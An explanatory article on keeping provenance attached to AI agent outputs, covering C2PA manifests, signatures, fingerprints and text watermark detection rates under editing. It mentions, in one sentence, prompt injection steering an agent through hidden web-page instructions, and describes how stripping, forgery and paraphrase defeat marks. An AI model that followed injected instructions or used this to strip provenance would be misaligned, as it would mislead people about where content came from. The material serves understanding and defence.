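# Can provenance stay attached to what AI agents produce?

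## What does it mean for provenance to stay attached?

Provenance is information about where something came from and what has happened to it since. For a painting, it might be a chain of sales receipts; for a digital file, it might be a signed note inside the file or a pattern hidden in the pixels. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats recording this information as one way to establish whether content is authentic. It adds that a known origin may contribute to trust but does not guarantee it, since a genuine picture can still mislead when someone presents it out of context. Provenance stays attached if a person who encounters the content after others have copied or edited it can still trace it to a true account of its source.

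AI agents make this harder. An agent is a system, usually a language model connected to software tools, that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to operate without continuous user input; pursue high-level goals that need planning (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own); handle loosely specified instructions across a range of tasks; and act directly on its surroundings (in practice, be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools).

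An agent's outputs travel because the agent can act. A chatbot's reply goes only to the person who asked for it, unless that person passes it on. An agent can save a file, send a message or change shared code, and the people who receive the result may never have seen the conversation that led to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws the same contrast between a language model, which can describe an investment strategy, and an agent with the right tools, which can place the trades. Agents also start other agents and work across company boundaries (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, *AI Identity*, 2026), so an output may pass through several systems before anyone reads it.

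Much of this material has carried no label. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documents up to the end of 2025 and found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Only three agents supported watermarking of the media they generated. The large providers have since begun to mark far more of their output, partly because EU law now requires it.

### A market report in three pieces

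Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a report on the heat pump market. The agent produces several pages of text, a chart saved as an image file, and a script that will refresh the figures each month. It submits the script as a commit, which is a saved set of code changes with a description. The analyst pastes three paragraphs into an email to a client. A colleague takes a screenshot of the chart for a slide. A developer merges the commit into the company's main codebase. So far nobody has meant to hide anything. Then someone decides to pass the work off as their own and tries to remove every sign of the agent from the text, the chart and the commit.

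A client who receives the email might want to know which model wrote it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same trained model have the same identity at the model level, even if they behave quite differently. So the client might also ask which agent wrote the email and who ran that agent. The agent is the model together with its configuration (its standing instructions, tools and access rights). The deployer is the organisation that controls this configuration, often a different company from the provider that developed the model. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

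Provenance also includes the agent's goal. The analyst may have asked for a neutral survey or a sales pitch, and a web page that the agent read may have contained hidden instructions that changed its course, an attack known as prompt injection. Finally, provenance includes the policies, or rules, in force while the agent worked, such as a ban on using confidential client data or a requirement that a person approve code before release. A mark can identify the model without recording the rest of the provenance. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark in text from the company's Claude models contains no information about the user, the organisation or the chat. OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, likewise warns that its checking tool does not identify who created content or why.

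### Hashes, signatures and error rates

Most provenance systems rely on a few standard tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, according to the *message digest* entry in NIST's security glossary. Anyone who recorded the hash of the agent's chart can therefore check whether a file is an exact copy of it.

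Anybody can compute a hash, so showing who vouches for a file takes a digital signature. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another that matches it. The private key produces the signature and the public key checks it, which, according to NIST's *digital signature* entry, establishes both the origin of the message and that nobody has altered it. A certificate links a particular public key to its owner, and is signed by a certification authority, a party that others already trust. The client who checks a signed chart thus relies on the authority to confirm whose key it is, on that key to verify the signature on the statement about the file, and on the hash to tie that statement to the file. These checks do not show whether the chart is right, because a company can put a valid signature on a false figure.

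These checks either pass or fail, whereas detectors for hidden patterns work with likelihoods and sometimes make mistakes. It therefore matters how high a detector's false-positive rate is, meaning the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked. Even when the rate is low, many of the detector's hits can be wrong if few items are marked. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports carry a watermark and the detector finds 180 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it will also flag 98 of the 9,800 unmarked reports, so more than a third of its 278 hits would be wrong.

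### Four carriers of provenance

The most detailed carrier is the embedded manifest, a signed statement inside a file about its origin and edits. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which presents manifests to users as Content Credentials. A manifest can record the tool, the time, whether AI was involved and what later edits did. It also contains a hash of the content, called a hard binding, which stops matching if the covered content changes. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checking tool can report that a manifest is "valid", meaning intact, or "trusted", meaning intact and signed by someone on the coalition's list. The format covers common image, video and audio files, PDFs and Office documents. The agent's chart could carry a manifest, but the screenshot is a new file that doesn't include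 it.

A signed record can also be kept outside the output, in a log or registry. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose that the deployer's own software, which the agent cannot control, should hash and sign each output as it leaves. An investigator could then establish which deployer released those exact bytes. The record would not show that the output was safe or complied with any policy, and if an attacker had steered the agent, the software would still sign the result. For the code in the example, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar record that ties the log of an agent's session to the commit it produced. Editing the output cannot remove a record stored elsewhere, but it can be hard to trace the output back to that record. The client who holds three pasted paragraphs has no pointer to the log, and if the analyst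 changed one comma, the text's hash no longer matches the signed one.

A watermark is an imperceptible statistical pattern in the words, pixels or sound of the content itself, which a matching detector can find. In Claude's text, a secret key helps to settle choices between words that would serve equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". The pattern goes wherever the words go, including into the analyst's email, but it depends on having enough of these choices. Three paragraphs offer fewer than a full report, and code offers fewer still, because most of it has to be exact. Watermarks in images and sound can hold a little data, sometimes enough for a reference number that leads back to a lost manifest. The C2PA standard calls this a soft binding.

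A fingerprint is a compact description of the chart that software computes and stores without adding anything to the chart itself. Software can later compare it with a description computed from the screenshot. Some glossaries use "digital fingerprint" as another name for an ordinary hash, but the kind meant here tolerates small changes, such as a new file format or a lower resolution. Because of this tolerance, two different charts may match. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends that a person review the matches and concludes that fingerprints cannot support high-confidence checks. The comparison also requires that someone has already stored the fingerprint. NIST raised the possibility that AI services could keep everything they generate and compare content found later against it, but noted in 2024 that the idea had received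 little study.

### Stripping and forgery

Stripping means removing provenance from an output. The colleague who took the screenshot stripped the chart's manifest without knowing it was there, while the person who wants to pass the work off as their own strips it deliberately. Forgery means giving an output false provenance. A rival might attach a manifest to a chart of invented figures so that it appears to come from the analyst's company, or discredit a report that a person wrote by putting an AI watermark on it. Young and colleagues call such attacks "reversals" because they make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

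Stripping leaves the client unable to tell where the work came from, while forgery gives the client a wrong answer and may leave an innocent company having to explain itself. A signature is strong against forgery, since nobody can produce it without the private key, but very weak against stripping, since anyone can delete it without a key. Watermarks tend to have the opposite strengths. They survive handling that would destroy a manifest, but Young and colleagues warn that someone who works out the algorithm can forge them. An attacker can also combine stripping and forgery by removing a true manifest and adding a false one.

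Some cases fit neither word well. If the analyst changes a growth forecast from 4% to 14% before sending the email, the watermark in the surrounding sentences may well survive. Nobody has forged the watermark, and the model wrote most of the passage, but the mark now accompanies a claim the model never made. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as a signal that Claude processed the content, and says the mark does not establish the content's full provenance.

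### Why a missing mark proves nothing by itself

A check may find no mark on AI-generated content for many reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI publish largely the same list: the model may predate marking, the product or file type may not support it, the passage or clip may be too short, editing may have removed the watermark, or a conversion may have dropped the metadata. Each company's checker also looks only for that company's own marks, so content from any other model can produce a blank result. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's tool reports no conclusion when it finds nothing.

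Marks on code can easily go missing without an attacker. Coding agents usually identify themselves through a commit's author name or a line in its message that names the agent as co-author. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical project in which language models generated all 2,778 commits, but only 788 carried either sign. The other 1,990, about 72%, looked like the work of people, largely because early agent sessions had inherited the login details of the computers they ran on. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million code repositories, attributed 850,157 commits to the coding agent Claude Code when it included signature lines in commit messages, but only about 28,000 when it left them out. *Agent or Human?* (2026) concludes that a "human" label on a commit means only that nobody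 recognised evidence of an agent, and that later detection cannot recover a signature someone has removed.

A missing mark is stronger evidence against AI authorship when more AI text keeps its mark. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a person or an AI wrote a passage, and that false positives are negligible. If 95% of AI passages still carry a detectable mark when they reach the reader, finding no mark cuts the chance of AI authorship from 50% to about 5%. If only 30% do, the chance falls only to 41%. Nobody knows the true share for text in general circulation, and an average would be a poor guide to the market report because someone has set out to remove the marks from those three pieces.

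C2PA advises people to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is a reasonable habit, but it also makes people cautious about honest work. By mid-May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed the coalition's conformance programme. Other tools write manifests too, but many cameras and editing programs don't. Young and colleagues see a risk that people will come to discredit authentic pictures merely because they lack provenance.

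## How does a signed manifest tie a file to its origin?

If the heat pump chart reaches the client with its manifest intact, the client's software can check it without contacting the agent, the deployer or the provider. The manifest contains nearly everything needed for the check, and the software already holds the rest, mainly a list of certification authorities. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out the format. Version 2.3 appeared in December 2025, and by July 2026 the coalition had moved on to version 2.4.

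### Assertions, claim and signature

A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are separate statements about the file, such as which program created it or that somebody cropped it. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim. According to *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025), there are 20 standard types of assertion, and developers can define others. A standard manifest must include at least two assertions. One records actions, beginning with whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. The other is the hard binding, the hash that ties the manifest to the content.

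When the agent's charting software exports the image, it records that it created the chart, states that AI generated it, and stores a hash of the image in the hard binding. It then hashes each of these assertions, puts those hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. If someone later makes one bar of the chart taller, the image no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they replace that hash, the hard binding no longer matches the claim. If they rewrite the claim, they break the signature, which only the holder of the private key can replace.

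The manifest sits inside the file, and a hash cannot cover itself, so the software leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation. It may also leave out other parts of the file, such as the descriptive metadata that cameras and editing programs add. The specification discourages this and requires validators to report it, because someone could then change a caption in that metadata without breaking the hard binding.

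The signer also does not take responsibility for everything in the file. The claim separates the signer's own assertions from those it gathered elsewhere, including anything a person typed in. If the analyst enters a name when exporting the chart, the manifest can include the name, but the signer does not vouch for it. Similarly, a GPS location in a photograph's ordinary metadata is not the signer's statement, even if the hash covers it, unless the signer repeats it in an assertion of its own. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA has designed its trust list for hardware and software rather than for people, so a manifest mostly identifies a product and the company behind it.

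### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that reads a manifest and tests it. It does the following, though not necessarily in this order:

1. Find the manifest, usually inside the file. A file can hold several, and the last one is the active manifest, which describes the current version.
2. Verify the signature on the claim, using the public key in the signer's certificate.
3. Trace that certificate to a certification authority the validator trusts, and confirm that the certificate was in force at the time of signing.
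4. Hash each assertion and compare the result with the claim.
5. Hash the content and compare the result with the hard binding.
6. Check the manifests of any earlier files that went into this one.

The C2PA Trust List contains certification authorities, not individual signers. An authority gets onto the list by following the coalition's certificate policy, and can then issue certificates to products that conform to the standard. Validators have to include this list, but their users can add other authorities or keep a private "address book" of signers they know. The result depends partly on who is checking. A newspaper might trust files signed with its own certificate, while a public checking site reports the same files as valid but not trusted.

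People may want to check a picture years later, after the signing certificate has expired. The signing software can request a time-stamp from an independent authority to certify when the signature existed. Validators then check whether the certificate was valid at that time instead of today. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid once the certificate expires.

An authority can also revoke a certificate early, for example after someone steals the key. The signing software can store proof in the manifest that the certificate had not been revoked. Otherwise the validator may have to query the authority online. C2PA makes this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking, but a validator that skips it may accept a revoked certificate.

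### Two ways to edit the chart

Suppose the colleague corrects the chart's title in an editor that supports the standard. The editor validates the incoming file, records the results and keeps the agent's manifest in the file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for earlier material that went into the current version. It then writes a new manifest, which names the original chart as the parent, records the edit and contains a hard binding for the new image. The editor signs this manifest with its own certificate. The client can see that the chart came from the agent's software and that another program changed it later.

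An ingredient can be a component or an input instead of a parent. If the colleague places the chart in a larger infographic, the chart is a component of the infographic. Material that helped to produce a file, such as the prompt given to an AI system, is an input, so the format can hold the analyst's instructions to the agent if the signing software records them.

Nobody can now test the original chart's hard binding, because the edited file doesn't contain the original pixels. A validator can confirm that the agent's manifest is unchanged, but the client has to trust the editor that the manifest matched the image when the editor opened it. The editor may also remove details from the old manifest, such as a location, but it must record the removal and may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

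The history also depends on the editor naming the source file. In 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that publishes open-source tools for the standard, changed its signing tool to add the source file as a parent by default. Even a careful editor won't sign every change, because C2PA recommends new manifests only at significant moments, such as when a file is created or exported from an editing program.

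Now suppose the colleague uses an editor that does not support the standard. The editor may copy the old manifest into the new file. The signature still passes because the claim hasn't changed, and the assertions still match. But the content hash no longer matches the file, so the validator rejects the manifest. The error is the same whether the colleague corrected a spelling mistake in the title, doubled the height of every bar, or only saved the picture with different compression. Alternatively, the editor may drop the manifest when it saves the file, which leaves the validator with nothing to test.

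The table assumes that every program that signs has a certificate from a listed authority.

| What happens to the chart | Signature | Content hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software signs it and nobody edits it | Passes | Matches | Trusted |
| A supporting editor changes the title | New signature passes | New hash matches | Trusted, with the agent's manifest as an ingredient |
| Another editor changes the title but keeps the old manifest | Passes | Fails | Invalid |
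| Another editor changes the title and drops the manifest | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | No credentials found |
| A supporting editor then opens and signs the file that lost its manifest | New signature passes | New hash matches | Trusted, but with unknown earlier history |

An investigator can learn slightly more from a broken manifest than from a missing one. The signature still shows that the original signer made the statement, but the mismatch between manifest and file could mean either that someone changed the chart or that the manifest belongs to a different file. The specification therefore advises programs not to display information from an invalid manifest, and requires a warning if they do. If the manifest is missing, the investigator has no statement to read unless a watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored copy.

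A file can also be rated "trusted" despite a gap in its provenance. When a program that supports C2PA edits and signs a chart that has already lost its manifest, the validator marks the ingredient's provenance as unknown, but the new manifest is sound. C2PA accepts such gaps on the grounds that people can still trust the file based on its latest signer. That may be enough for a client who wants to know which program last exported the chart, but it is little help to one who wants to know which model made it.

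### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Content provenance* documentation includes a sample checker result for an image. The result lists the issuer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the model as "gpt-image", the generation time as 18:34 UTC on 27 July 2026, and the manifest as trusted. The checker shows that it has detected OpenAI's credentials only if the manifest is valid or trusted, identifies OpenAI as the issuer, and records that AI generated the image.

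OpenAI's checker reads manifests only in images, and for audio it looks only for a watermark. It returns "not detected" both for an image with a broken manifest and for an image with none, but a separate field distinguishes the two. For positive results, the same field distinguishes valid manifests from trusted ones.

Claude's credentials are worded more cautiously. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a small signed note in the file's metadata, stating that Claude may have made or processed the file. Like Claude's text watermark, the note does not identify the user. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to translate or convert existing work, so a chart that the analyst drew by hand could get the same kind of note as one that Claude designed.

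Whether a file made with Claude has a manifest also depends on where Claude is running. Anthropic builds its text watermark into the model's output, but adds Content Credentials only on platforms that offer Claude's file-generation features. If an agent uses Claude to write a plotting script and then runs it on the deployer's own computer, the chart will probably have no manifest unless the deployer's software adds one.

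OpenAI's sample result leaves out the agent, the deployer, the goal and the policies. The standard would let a signer record them in custom assertions, but the coalition also wants creators to control what their files reveal. An analyst, for example, may have good reasons to keep a confidential prompt out of a file sent to clients.

### Conformance and security levels

The client also needs a reason to believe that the charting software signs accurate statements and protects its private key. C2PA launched its conformance programme in June 2025 partly to provide that assurance. The programme covers products that create or check manifests, as well as certification authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the requirements, and C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. As of its July 2026 guidance, more than 120 companies not yet on the list had expressed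 interest, and applicants faced a queue.

C2PA describes a place on the list as an "independent signal" that a product works correctly, but how independent it is depends on who checked the product. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a presentation given shortly before the launch, explains that makers would at first just declare that they met the requirements. The organisers chose this approach because audits were complicated and they wanted to start quickly. A buyer would do well to ask whether a listed product has had any outside testing.

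The conformance programme launched with two security levels, some months before version 2.3 of the specification. SSL.com, which sells certificates, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that Level 2 requires stricter controls than Level 1, including hardware-backed security. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

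The security level appears in the signer's certificate, so validators can read it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page explains that a product's design sets the highest level it can reach, but a particular copy may receive a certificate at a lower one. A validator could therefore report two charts as "trusted" even though one signer guards its key much better than the other. OpenAI's sample result doesn't include the security level, so a user would need a more detailed tool to compare the two signers.

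### Sound signatures on false statements

A valid signature does not guarantee that the chart's figures are correct or, as C2PA states explicitly, that the provenance information is true. If the charting software mistakenly records that a person drew the image, its signature proves only that the software recorded this. Better key protection would make it harder for an outsider to sign in the software's name, but it would not prevent such a mistake.

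*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a longer technical study, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. It warns that relying on it too soon could mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

The coalition had already defended its use of certificates in 2025, pointing out that websites and signed PDFs rely on the same technology, which has been in use for more than 30 years. That is a good argument for the cryptography, but it doesn't show that each product records the right facts or that each validator explains them well. The coalition had not then requested an independent review of its specifications, although it knew of two public ones, from NIST and from the US National Security Agency with partner agencies. For now, the critics' caution seems sensible where a wrong answer would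 do serious harm. A manifest is still useful evidence in such cases, but someone should check it against other records.

### Manifests in text and code

A plain text file has no separate place for metadata. As late as September 2025, C2PA listed text among the formats that could not hold a manifest, so the manifest had to go in a separate file or online. C2PA version 2.3 added support for manifests inside plain text documents. Software encodes the manifest as a run of invisible characters and adds it to the text.

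Version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a manifest to text, including the invisible characters, according to the documentation for *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library. In source code and other formats that allow comments, the manifest can go in a clearly marked block. Another library, *c2pa_structured_text*, can write and read these blocks. The script in the market report could carry a manifest this way.

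According to the first library's documentation, the invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but the hard binding still covers the whole text. To check it, a validator removes the hidden characters, converts the rest to a standard form so that different encodings of the same accented letter give the same result, and computes the hash. If the analyst copies three paragraphs and misses the hidden characters, the client receives no manifest. If the selection includes them, the hash doesn't match because the rest of the report is missing. The specification calls for validators to reject the manifest in that case and, if possible, to report that the passage looks like part of a longer signed text.

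The same thing happens to the script if a developer changes a line and keeps the old manifest. Manifests in text therefore work much better for documents that people pass on whole, such as press releases, than for reports that people quote and trim.

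## How much copying and editing can a text watermark survive?

The client who received three paragraphs pasted from the heat pump report has no manifest to check, but the text may still carry a watermark. Whether a detector can find it depends on how many words the model could have chosen differently, and how many of those words people have since changed.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "Sales rose", the model might give "sharply" a 60% chance and "steeply" 40%.

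Normally the draw uses a random number that nobody keeps. A watermarking system instead uses numbers it can recompute later. It feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function that gives every candidate token a number. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same numbers. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows the digits can tell from a list of the moves that they came from pi.

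To check a passage, the detector recomputes those numbers token by token and tests whether the chosen tokens have high numbers more often than chance would explain. It doesn't need the prompt, and in most designs it doesn't need to run a language model.

### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that is easiest to understand. Before each token, the system picks a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. If "steeply" is green and "sharply" is not, the chance of "steeply" might rise from 40% to 55%. People who write without the key use green tokens only as often as expected by chance.

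Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens in the passage and g the number that turn out to be green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The test measures how far the real count is from that figure, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose the green list is half the vocabulary and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens. Unmarked text would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high. If a 1% false positive rate is acceptable, the threshold can be a z of about 2.3, which requires only 117 green tokens.

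At a fixed share of green tokens, doubling the z score takes four times as much text. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 3 for 100 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 6 for 400.

However, the green list changes what the model is likely to write. Favouring green tokens strongly makes the wording awkward, while a weaker preference leaves a watermark that can be detected only in long passages.

### Leaving the odds alone

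In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this trade-off. *TextSeal2*, a study from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), sets out the rule. The key gives each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the model gives "sharply" a probability of 60% and "steeply" 40%, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the software writes "steeply". A different key would give different numbers, but across all possible keys the software would still pick "sharply" exactly 60% of the time. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free.

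The detector gives each token a score of −ln(1−R). In unmarked text these scores average 1, so the scores of 200 tokens add up to about 200, give or take 14. The total is higher in marked text because the winning tokens tend to have a high R.

Aaronson's rule always picks the same next word given the same key and preceding words, so anyone who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. Later designs therefore add some randomness back.

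SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token with a tournament. As *Claude now watermarks its text* explains, the key and the preceding tokens determine whether each token gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. The software draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, eight for a three-round tournament, and pairs them off. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners are paired again using the next round's 0s and 1s, until one is left.

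A likely word can enter the tournament several times, which gives it several chances to win, while an implausible word rarely enters. If all eight entries are the same word, that word wins regardless of the key, and the step adds no watermark signal. The detector checks for an excess of 1s among the tokens of the finished text. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, distinguish two ways of scoring the tokens, a plain average and a Bayesian score.

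Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. On quality, Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind test that applied SynthID-Text to part of the traffic to Gemini models. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw none either. Anthropic's internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

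### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI released its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It too is distortion-free, and it explicitly limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. Li Xiang, first author of the technical report, gave an example in Fan Xiaoli's (樊晓丽, 2026) *China Science Daily* article, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so averaged over all keys, the chance stays at 50%.

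Entropy measures how random a choice is. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits. In Li's example, the key therefore uses up about 12% of the randomness, whereas Aaronson's rule uses up all of it. With textGrain, the provider sets the maximum share the key can use up in advance.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how textGrain watermarks text. The system sorts the vocabulary into blocks and fills a table with keyed numbers, using one row per block and a fixed number of columns. It selects a column, then shifts probability towards the blocks with high numbers in that column, as far as the budget allows. Averaged over the columns, every block keeps its original probability. The system then draws a token with fresh randomness. According to Fan, OpenAI found no practically significant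 loss of performance when it ran its Astra model on several standard benchmarks with the watermark on.

Entropy limits every watermark design. Sander and colleagues proved that a distortion-free watermark cannot supply more evidence per token, on average, than the entropy its key removes. A better design can use more of the model's available choice among tokens, but it cannot create a detectable signal where the model had no choice.

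### What copying and editing do to the pattern

Copying text doesn't damage the watermark, because it keeps the words and their order. The watermark remains when someone pastes the passage into an email, changes the file format or retypes it. An excerpt loses only the scores of its first few tokens, because those scores depend on preceding words that are now missing.

Mixing watermarked text with other text is more of a problem. Suppose the analyst puts the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens into an email with 800 tokens of their own. About 400 of those will be green by chance, so the email has about 530 green tokens out of 1,000. That gives a z of 1.9, too low for the 1% threshold. A detector can test shorter stretches separately, as Meta's does, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so each test has to meet a stricter threshold.

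Replacing one token can weaken the watermark at several positions, because the detector works out each token's number from the tokens before it. The change spoils the token's own score and the scores of the tokens just after it. Meta's tests used the three preceding tokens. With that setting, if someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only about 66% (0.9 to the fourth power) keep both their original wording and context. If someone replaces 25%, about 32% do. In the green-list example, replacing 10% would cut the surplus of 30 green tokens to about 20 and lower z from 4.2 to 2.8. Replacing 25% would cut the surplus to just under 10 and lower z to 1.3. The same number of changes would do less harm if they were all in one paragraph, because they would affect many of the same tokens.

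OpenAI's own results show a similar drop. Fan reports that in 400-token texts, OpenAI's detector found the watermark 92% of the time before any edits, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they replaced a quarter. A careful editor could easily change that many words without trying to hide where the text came from. People who do want to hide it have stronger methods, which a later section covers.

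Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" but that replacing every word will. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Changing one word in ten does not erase the pattern, but it reduces the detector's successes by more than a quarter.

Theory suggests that textGrain is especially sensitive to heavy editing when the model had few choices of words in the original text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied what share of the tokens must keep their mark for any detector to succeed as texts get longer. In a 10,000-token document where the model's favourite next word typically has a 90% chance, about 10% of the tokens would need to keep their mark under textGrain, against about 3% under Aaronson's rule. These figures leave out constant factors, which can matter in practice. The gap closes when the model has plenty of choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee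 attribute the gap to the fixed number of columns in the table, not to the entropy budget. More columns would help up to a point, but would require more computation for every token.

Translating the report with an unmarked tool removes the original watermark, because translation replaces the words that carry the pattern. If the client uses a marked version of Claude instead, the translation carries Claude's watermark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. But when Claude corrects only the grammar of a human draft, the pattern can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them for a detector to find it.

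### Short, factual and code passages

Some text carries little of the watermark even before editing, because the model has almost no choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. A market report has many similar cases, such as company names, dates and sales figures, so its summary and commentary probably carry more of the watermark than its tables do.

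Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Developers can lower a model's "temperature" to make it choose its most likely words more often. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, so there are no random choices left for a distortion-free watermark to use. An agent's deployer may choose a low temperature to get consistent results and unintentionally weaken the watermark.

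Code is even harder to watermark. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of low-entropy text, which is particularly difficult to watermark. In the script that refreshes the heat pump figures, a line that begins "import pandas as" almost has to end with "pd". Comments and variable names can vary more, so the watermark is likely to be concentrated there, and a developer who deletes the comments may delete much of the evidence.

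Code is also repetitive. The keyed numbers depend on the last few tokens, so when those tokens recur, the system would make the same choice, and counting it twice would exaggerate the evidence. Detectors therefore count each combination only once. When Sander and colleagues had models reason at length, 34% of positions in programming tasks repeated an earlier context, compared with 16% for everyday questions.

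A longer text does not always make a watermark detectable when the model has little choice in what to write. On competition mathematics, the best system Meta tested found the watermark in only 41% of answers after 2,048 tokens, with one false positive allowed per thousand. Most of the systems do well on ordinary prose at about a tenth of that length. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks with three levels of entropy and found that none performed consistently across the levels.

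### How often detectors find the mark

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's headline detection rates are about 80% for 200-token passages and about 95% for 400-token passages. These figures are for passages about psychology, with a target of 1% false positives. OpenAI described detection as "substantially lower" for subjects with less flexible wording, such as mathematics. It also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but did not publish the comparison.

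Meta's researchers did publish one, in which an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered everyday questions and solved short programming problems with different watermarks. They set each detector to allow one false positive in a thousand. For the everyday questions, they compared the systems at settings that produced equally varied answers, because a watermark that uses up more randomness is easier to detect. TextSeal2 is Meta's replacement for its earlier watermark, TextSeal.

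| Watermark | Everyday answers, 200 tokens | The same, with speculative decoding | Code, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| textGrain (Meta's version) | 89% | 67% | 46% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | 39% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | 55% |

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a model. A smaller model drafts several tokens ahead, and the larger model keeps the ones it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. These replacements made up more than a third of the text in Meta's tests, and in most systems they either lose the watermark or carry a different one. OpenAI's method for handling them raised textGrain's detection rate from 67% to 84%, but each round produced about 5% fewer tokens. Detection rates therefore depend on how a model is run as well as on the watermark, and users seldom know how a provider runs its models.

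The ranking deserves some caution because Meta was comparing its own product with its competitors'. Meta also had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not released the code, and OpenAI's settings may differ. AutoMark, another recent design, did better on code than all four, at 59%. Every system still did poorly on code, even though the code answers were longer than the prose. These results are also for unedited code, and the script in the heat pump example will soon be edited.

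Detectors can identify more watermarked text by giving less weight to tokens that were nearly inevitable. An optional test from Meta does this by using a second language model to estimate how much choice there was at each point. This raised detection by 4 to 23 percentage points at 200 tokens, and both textGrain and TextSeal2 reached 97% on everyday answers. The same watermarks still did best, and almost every watermark still disappeared when a language model paraphrased the answers.

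### What a positive result is worth

How much a flag can be trusted depends on how common marked text is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 unedited passages with a detector that finds 80% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. If one passage in ten carries the mark, the detector correctly flags 800 passages and wrongly flags 90, so about 90% of its flags are right. If one in a hundred carries the mark, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 99, so about 45% of its flags are right.

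The table also includes the 17% detection rate that OpenAI measured after heavy editing and the 89% that Meta measured for SynthID-Text with a stricter threshold.

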